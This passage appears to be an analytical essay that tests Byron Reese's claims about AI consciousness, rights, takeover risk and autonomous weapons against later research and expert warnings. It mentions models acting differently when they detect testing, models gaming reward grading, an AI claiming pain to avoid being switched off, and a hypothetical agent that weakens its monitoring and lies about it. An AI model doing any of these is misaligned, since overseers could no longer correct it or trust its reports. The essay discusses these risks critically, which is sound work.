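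Reese observed that a child who has seen only cats with tails will recognise a Manx as a cat without one, whereas a program needed a million labelled photographs. Part of his point still holds, since language models learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. But they have applied what they learned to new cases, which Reese said machine learning couldn't do.

Reese was also wrong about the Turing test. In 1950 Alan Turing suggested that within about 50 years a computer would fool an average questioner 30 percent of the time after five minutes of typed conversation. Reese told Foerch that "we're nowhere near having that", and he told Wiltz that feeding a machine everything ever written wouldn't necessarily produce something that passes. Jones and Bergen (2025) reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that people who chatted for five minutes with a human and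 GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73 percent of the time. The researchers had told the model to adopt a persona, and it did much worse without that instruction. Even so, it had learned to write mainly from enormous amounts of text, the approach Reese had doubted would be enough.

AI's progress in mathematics is even harder to reconcile with Reese's position. In *Unconscious by default?* (December 2026), the neuroscientist Steve Fleming calls the advances AI had made in the field in the preceding weeks "staggering". He takes them as a sign that people now live among "alien intelligences", which psychologists will need to study much as they study people.

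Reese had suggested that creative work might require consciousness. Anyone who still thinks so has to say either that an AI that finds new mathematics is conscious or that finding new mathematics isn't creative. It's much easier to drop the assumption, as Reese had partly done by 2020, when he said that the 37th move in one of AlphaGo's Go games "had to be a creative move", though he didn't think the program experienced anything.

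Reese based his doubts about AGI on particular things he thought machine learning couldn't do, and it has since done several of them. None of this amounts to Commander Data, and people can argue about whether a system that works mostly through text and code is as versatile as a person.

### Could a machine be conscious?

AI's current abilities hardly affect Reese's doubt about consciousness. He explained why on *This Anthro Life* with the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the Berkeley philosopher John Searle. A librarian who knows no Chinese sits in a room full of books. People outside push questions in Chinese under the door. The librarian looks up the first symbol, follows it from one book to another, then copies out some symbols and passes them back. The answers are witty and perfect. The question is whether the librarian understands Chinese. Reese said a computer does nothing more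 than the librarian does.

He thought both answers were reasonable and didn't take the question further. A common reply to Searle is that the librarian doesn't understand but the whole system of librarian and books does. Searle answered that the librarian could memorise all the books and still not know what a single symbol meant. Whoever is right, the story assumes that the room's answers are flawless, so it can't show that there is anything a machine couldn't do, though it may show that a machine could do everything without understanding any of it.

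Reese said on the same podcast that there is no middle ground on whether people are machines, and that engineers either can make a human in a laboratory or can't. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, holds a position that doesn't fit this choice. Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he challenges the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. On this view, people could be entirely physical and a computer could still feel nothing, however clever it became. In Troy (2026), *The AI Consciousness Trap with Dr. Anil Seth*, a podcast from October, he explained why he thinks today's AI isn't conscious and why nobody should try to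 make it so.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told *The Telegraph* the opposite the same month. "AI has just as much subjective experience as we do," he said, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious*. He argued that AI models change their behaviour when they think someone is testing them, so they are aware of the test, and that being aware is pretty much the same as being conscious.

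The last step is the weak one because "aware" can mean either that a system detects something and acts on it or that it has an experience. Reese's contrast between measuring temperature and feeling warmth helps separate the two meanings. A model that detects a test is certainly aware in the first sense, but Hinton needs some further reason to think it has an experience.

Fleming finds both "of course AI is not conscious" and "your AI is probably already conscious" dubious. Researchers already study consciousness, he notes, contrary to Reese's claim that nobody knows how to ask about it scientifically. They compare what people do consciously with what they do unconsciously, and have linked consciousness to functions such as metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Experiments could help to settle whether those functions need biology. Fleming objects that if sceptics count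 every measurable ability as mere intelligence, they have ruled out conscious AI by argument before doing any experiment. He compares the question to the 19th-century search for a vital spark that separated living things from dead matter. Biologists never found the spark, but they no longer needed it once they could explain life in detail.

That may happen with consciousness. But someone who thinks feeling warmth is more than any set of functions will say Fleming's experiments explain the functions but not the feeling. The comparison with life assumes that this worry will fade, which it hasn't so far.

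### Pain and rights

Reese thought the answer would matter in practice. He told Seedcamp that if an AGI can feel pain, it may have rights, and its owner may no longer be entitled to order it to unblock the toilet. He pointed out that doctors once operated on babies without anaesthetic because they thought babies couldn't feel pain, and that until the mid-1990s American vets were taught that animals couldn't either.

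In 2020, Reese said that some day a computer will say it is in pain, and nobody will know whether it means it or has worked out that saying so will keep it switched on. He thought people should give it the benefit of the doubt ("like it or not you're gonna have to believe it"), because otherwise they risk creating conscious beings and enslaving them.

This is hard to reconcile with what he told Seedcamp about Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote a simple chatbot in the 1960s and was disturbed to see people grow attached to it. Weizenbaum came to think that when a computer says "I understand", it's just a lie, and Reese said there was something to that. If a program saying "I understand" is no evidence that it understands, then we need more than its saying "I'm in pain" to conclude that it feels pain.

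A baby's cry is better evidence of pain than a chatbot's complaint. A baby has a nervous system much like an adult's and doesn't learn to cry from descriptions of crying. A language model has learned from millions of human descriptions of pain, so it could produce the words "that hurts" whether or not it felt anything. Giving a baby anaesthetic is also a modest precaution, whereas believing every chatbot that complains could mean giving up a technology more than a billion people use. It makes more sense to take small precautions with machines now and to look for better evidence than their own words before taking drastic ones.

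Hinton goes further than Reese and says it is hypocritical to give intelligent beings like AI fewer rights than people have. Fleming suggests that people might come to accept that a machine has all the functions they associate with consciousness and still owe it nothing, because moral status may depend on features of living things, such as frailty and the need to keep themselves alive. By that standard, a trout would have a stronger claim to moral status than a chatbot.

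## Whether to fear AI: takeover, killer robots and the case for optimism

Reese thought people might one day mistreat a conscious machine, but he worried very little about machines harming people. When hosts asked about AI taking over the world, he mostly explained why people find the idea convincing.

One of his explanations was evolution. He told Foerch that it's better to mistake a rock for a bear and run away than to mistake a bear for a rock and get eaten. People inherited this caution, so they expect the worst even after thousands of years of improvement. He also blamed films, telling Seedcamp that people who repeatedly watch machines rebel on screen start to think it could really happen, a mistake he called "reasoning from fictional evidence".

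Both explanations are plausible, but someone whose fear of AI came from *The Terminator* could still be in danger from AI. Not everyone who was afraid got the idea from a film, either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligent machines since the early 2000s, described the same mistake in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He was tired of people bringing up *The Terminator* when he raised the subject.

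The saying about the bear is an argument for caution. Suppose getting eaten is a thousand times worse than running away. Running is then the better choice whenever the chance of a bear is above one in a thousand, so a sensible person will run from hundreds of rocks. A long history of false alarms doesn't show that the policy is wrong. Whether it suits AI depends on how likely a takeover is and how much harm the precautions would do. They could do a lot of harm, because Reese expected AI to help cure diseases and people would die during a long delay.

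### Rapid self-improvement

The Seedcamp hosts raised a scenario they associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which early success in AI attracts more researchers, AI systems begin to improve themselves, and superintelligence could arrive so quickly that people need to prepare for it now. Reese said the only real evidence for this was movies. He pointed to the unfinished attempt to simulate a worm's 302 neurons, and said a machine whose IQ climbed from 100 to a thousand to a million was as speculative as any other story. "You can't rebut it because it is not based on any evidence," he said.

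Reese was right that nobody in 2018 had seen an AI system set off this kind of runaway improvement. But the scenario comes from an argument, which people can rebut by attacking its premises. The mathematician I. J. Good published it in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beats people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so in that case the film-makers were learning from the argument. One objection is that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, so researchers can start to test this.

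Reese had used similar reasoning earlier in the same conversation, when asked what drew him to AI. He said that once people teach a machine to do something, they can usually double its ability over and over. He said it could be very interesting if a machine could reason and its reasoning ability kept doubling.

### Was anyone in the field worried?

Reese told Wiltz that none of the people who say AI will take over the world are "in the field". That roughly fits the people he usually named, since Stephen Hawking was a physicist and Elon Musk and Bill Gates are businessmen, but it wasn't true of everyone. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-wrote the 2014 newspaper article in which Hawking gave one of his best-known warnings. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Stuart Russell*, Russell's textbook has introduced millions of people to AI. Roman Yampolskiy, whom Reese interviewed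 for Voices in AI, is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety and wrote the book *Artificial Superintelligence*.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives a better idea of opinion in the field. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task. The median researcher thought a good outcome considerably more likely than a bad one, but gave a 5 percent chance to something as bad as human extinction. These researchers were less alarmed than Musk, but they clearly didn't think the idea too silly to discuss.

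By November 2026 some of the most prominent people in the field were much more worried. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave three lectures in Toronto that Geoffrey Hinton hosted. He opened by claiming that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and make the decisions that humans make today, and that anyone trying to stop them would have as little chance as one person against the US military. He put the risk for the next year alone at about 10 percent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Hinton said that superintelligence is closer than people expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

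Christiano's definition doesn't require robots. Reese repeated to Wiltz a joke that anyone facing a robot uprising should wait 15 minutes for the batteries to run out, but software in a data centre doesn't depend on batteries.

Reese had used the calm of people in the field as a reason not to worry. Anyone who found that persuasive in 2018 should find the alarm of Hinton and Christiano at least somewhat persuasive now. Their warnings don't show that a takeover will happen, because nobody has a track record of predicting such things and the 10 percent estimate is one expert's judgement.

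### Why Reese was an optimist

Reese was calm about AI mainly because of his view of history. He argued that technology multiplies what people can do and that, although some people use it to do harm, more want to build than to destroy, so the result is good on balance. He expected AI to do more good than most technologies because it makes everybody smarter.

Reese gave both Seedcamp and Ruh the example of farming. For 10,000 years, growing food took the labour of 90 percent of people, and in the West it now takes 2 percent. The wealth this created helped people live longer, end legal slavery and establish human rights. His evidence that builders outnumber destroyers was that humans have survived. About 70,000 years ago, he said, there may have been only a thousand breeding pairs, one epidemic or famine away from extinction. He argued that a species more evil than good would never have recovered.

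The farming example is strong evidence that technology can make people much better off. The near-extinction is less helpful to Reese's case, because it shows how close humans came to dying out. If they had, nobody would be here to discuss their record, so the survivors of any species will look back on an unbroken run of survival.

Destroyers could also do more harm than builders can offset, even if builders outnumber them. Suppose that only one person in a million wants to kill as many others as possible, which is 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Builders could easily offset the harm those people did with swords, but if the 8,000 could engineer a virus, they might kill more people than everybody else could save. Reese seems to have shared some of this worry. The topics listed for The Disruptors' *REPLAY* (2020), a podcast interview, include why he was "a little worried" about bioterrorism.

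The Seedcamp hosts asked Reese whether he gave AI a 90 percent chance of turning out well, or whether there was perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance of disaster. He didn't give a number. He said it was hard to find a technology that had magnified people's abilities and been bad for them, and called the opposite view "unproven in the extreme".

A number would have been useful, because people can succeed for a long time despite a serious risk. If every century carried a 1 percent chance of collapse, people would still have a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 centuries without one. The 10,000 years that Reese cites therefore can't rule out a risk of that size, even if AI is no more dangerous than earlier technologies. They are weaker evidence if AI is a new kind of thing. Reese told the same hosts that in forecasting "everything's a straight-line, until one day it isn't", and he warned that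 narrow AI fails when the future stops resembling the past. A forecast of progress based on earlier progress can fail in the same way.

### Ten IQ points

Reese told Seedcamp that he found it very hard to see AI as a bad thing because it makes everybody smarter. If that were bad, he argued, it would be great if everyone woke up tomorrow with 10 fewer IQ points, which nobody believes.

Bostrom had made a more careful version of this argument with Toby Ord in 2006. *The Reversal Test* says that people who object to both raising and lowering intelligence should explain why the present level happens to be the best one. It's a good test for someone who dislikes the idea of cleverer people. Bostrom later became one of the best-known people warning about superintelligence, which is consistent with the paper. An extra 10 IQ points for everyone would leave people in charge of how they used them, while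 a machine much cleverer than people, with goals of its own, might not leave people in charge.

Reese's example of farming depends on the same condition, because humans have been in charge for all of those 10,000 years. Farm animals have fared worse. When the hosts asked what people would be ashamed of in 50 years, Reese said keeping animals in "abhorrent conditions". He expected this to change when laboratory-grown meat was cheaper and tasted better, rather than because people suddenly became kinder. This is a fairly grim precedent for living alongside something more intelligent, even if most people mean well.

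### Social media and violence

The hosts also mentioned an earlier guest, Tristan Harris, who led the Time Well Spent campaign and argued that technology can harm its users. They described a recent *New York Times* article about research linking social media use in Germany to attacks on refugees. Reese asked whether social media made people violent or violent people used social media.

It was the right question, and Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz had tried to answer it in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*. They found that the link largely disappeared when local internet access failed. An outage wouldn't make people less violent by nature, so this suggests that social media contributed to the attacks.

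A host then suggested that technology was making both the good and the bad more extreme, and that one could only hope nobody would "detonate something that is irreversible". Reese said he wouldn't defend every use of technology, but that more people use the internet for good than for evil. Elsewhere in the interview he gave examples that few people had predicted, such as programmers giving away their software and strangers writing a free encyclopedia without credit. These are good examples, and he may well be right about the internet as a whole, but he didn't address the host's worry about irreversible harm. People can keep the internet's benefits while they try to reduce the violence, but they can't make up for an irreversible disaster later.

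### Teaching a machine right from wrong

In the interview, Espinal suggested that people behave well on average because they need one another for defence, reproduction and emotional support. He asked whether people could rely on AI systems to behave well if the systems didn't need anyone.

Reese accepted that this could be a problem. He said people would have to program AI to follow an ethical code, and he called this "an inherently very hard thing to do". People are bad at stating their own codes, which are full of exceptions and differ from person to person. Luckily, he said, almost everyone agrees on some broad ideas, for example that life is better than death and that building is better than destroying.

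This was an important concession, because Reese's optimism rested on humans being a cooperative species, and he had just agreed that machines might not share that trait. The broad ideas don't help much either, since almost everyone agrees that life is better than death but people still disagree about euthanasia and war. Reese also didn't mention a problem with training. Engineers train a modern AI model partly by rewarding some of its outputs, and Christiano worries that this teaches models to game the grading rather than to help people. Even a perfect ethical code would be of little use if a model learned only to appear to follow it.

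Later in the interview, Reese said that AI is "not a scary technology" and that people should talk about it without fear. But his argument about builders and destroyers concerns what people choose to do with technology and doesn't cover a system that does something its users never wanted.

Suppose a company gives an AI agent a long programming job, and the agent weakens the software that monitors it because the monitoring keeps interrupting the work. When an engineer asks, the agent denies it. Nobody at the company wanted harm, so it makes no difference here whether builders outnumber destroyers.

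Reese could reply that new machines always have accidents and that engineers learn from them, which is how flying became safe. That's a good reply as long as people notice the accidents and can recover from them. An agent that weakens the monitoring of its actions and denies doing so makes accidents harder to notice, and people couldn't recover from the kind of takeover Christiano describes.

### Killer robots

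Reese was much gloomier about weapons. In the published transcripts he mentions war only in passing, telling Ruh that technology has made warfare more efficient and Seedcamp that AI will affect it. His full argument is in *Use of Robots in War* (2018), which Gigaom published on 7 June as an excerpt from the book. There he asks whether people should build robots that decide for themselves whom to kill, and says nobody doubts that people can build them.

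Supporters say these weapons would kill fewer civilians, because a robot follows its instructions exactly and a tired or frightened soldier may not. Reese grants that this may be true, but he thinks armies want the weapons because they expect robots to be more effective than soldiers, fear that their enemies are building them, and want to lose fewer of their own people. He calls it "chilling" that a government that can fight without losing soldiers faces fewer political consequences for going to war and may do so more often.

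He then argues that people have accepted killer robots for more than a century in the form of land mines. A mine follows a crude rule, exploding if something weighs more than 50 pounds, and it kills a child as readily as a soldier. If a company had sold a mine that could tell them apart by weight or stride, or one that detected gunpowder, armies would have bought it. He considers the difference between a mine and the Terminator "only a matter of degree", because a series of such improvements ends with a robot that makes the whole decision.

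Each of those improvements is welcome if the army was going to lay the mine anyway. But the comparison with a cruder mine doesn't apply if an autonomous weapon replaces a soldier who could have refused to fire. A drone can also search for people, while a mine stays in place. These may be differences of degree, but they're large enough to matter.

Reese doubts that a ban on AI weapons would work. He says a nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but nobody can say how much AI makes a weapon illegal. GPS receivers have built-in limits on speed and altitude to prevent their use in guiding missiles, but software is almost impossible to contain. A South Korean company was selling an automatic gun turret that needed a human to approve each shot, and it had added that step only because customers asked for it. Anyone could switch such a step off. Governments would also fear an "AI gap", as Americans had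 feared bomber and missile gaps during the Cold War.

Defining AI weapons is a less serious problem than Reese suggests. A treaty could regulate who decides to fire instead of how much AI a weapon contains. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines did something similar by banning mines that go off when a person steps on them or comes close. Nuclear weapons are also less clear-cut than he says, since inspectors have to find a bomb programme before anything explodes, and the same centrifuges can make fuel for a power station or a bomb.

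His points about the switch and the fear of falling behind are much stronger. An inspector who sees a drone with an approval step can't tell whether its owner will use that step in a war. Fear has also weakened the mine treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left because of the threat from Russia.

Reese gave his own opinion here, although he told several hosts that the book never gives it. That opinion doesn't fit easily with his general optimism. In this excerpt, governments build weapons that most people may not want, because each government fears the others. Intagliata reported for *Scientific American* that 61 percent of adults in a 26-country poll opposed killer robots, up from 56 percent two years before. Reese told Wiltz that public opinion was the most powerful social force of the modern era and that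 politicians follow it. If so, a ban should have had a good chance. He can still say that technology does more good than harm overall, but he can't infer that a particular technology will turn out well just because most people want it to.

The excerpt mentions a 2014 United Nations meeting on killer robots. On 21 November 2026, talks in Geneva ended with a pledge to hold further discussions, meant to produce new rules within two years. About 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), and the agreement does not settle whether they will be. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes the reluctant states as the ones that have the technology.

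This is close to what Reese expected. His prediction that a ban would fail is still untested because there is no ban, but the countries resisting one are those with the most to give up. The decision to keep talking is at most weak evidence against him.

### The one way it could all go wrong

Reese did think general disaster could come in one way, if people stopped believing in a better future. "I think pessimism is what will get us all killed," he told Seedcamp. In his view, progress depends on people who see a problem and decide to solve it, and if enough of them ask why they should bother, the work won't get done. He told Ruh that, comets aside, this loss of belief was "the only fatal illness".

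Reese was right that despair can make people give up. But someone who thinks AI is dangerous may work harder to make it safe, as Christiano has done for much of his career. Reese accepted a similar point about films. He used to hate gloomy science fiction films, but came to see them as warnings after reading a remark by the novelist Frank Herbert that the purpose of science fiction is sometimes to keep the future from happening.

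The harmful belief is that nothing will help, and Reese came closest to it when he wrote about killer robots, although he added that he was "eager to be proved wrong". Only the people who keep negotiating can prove him wrong, and they would have little reason to continue if they shared his view that a ban won't work.
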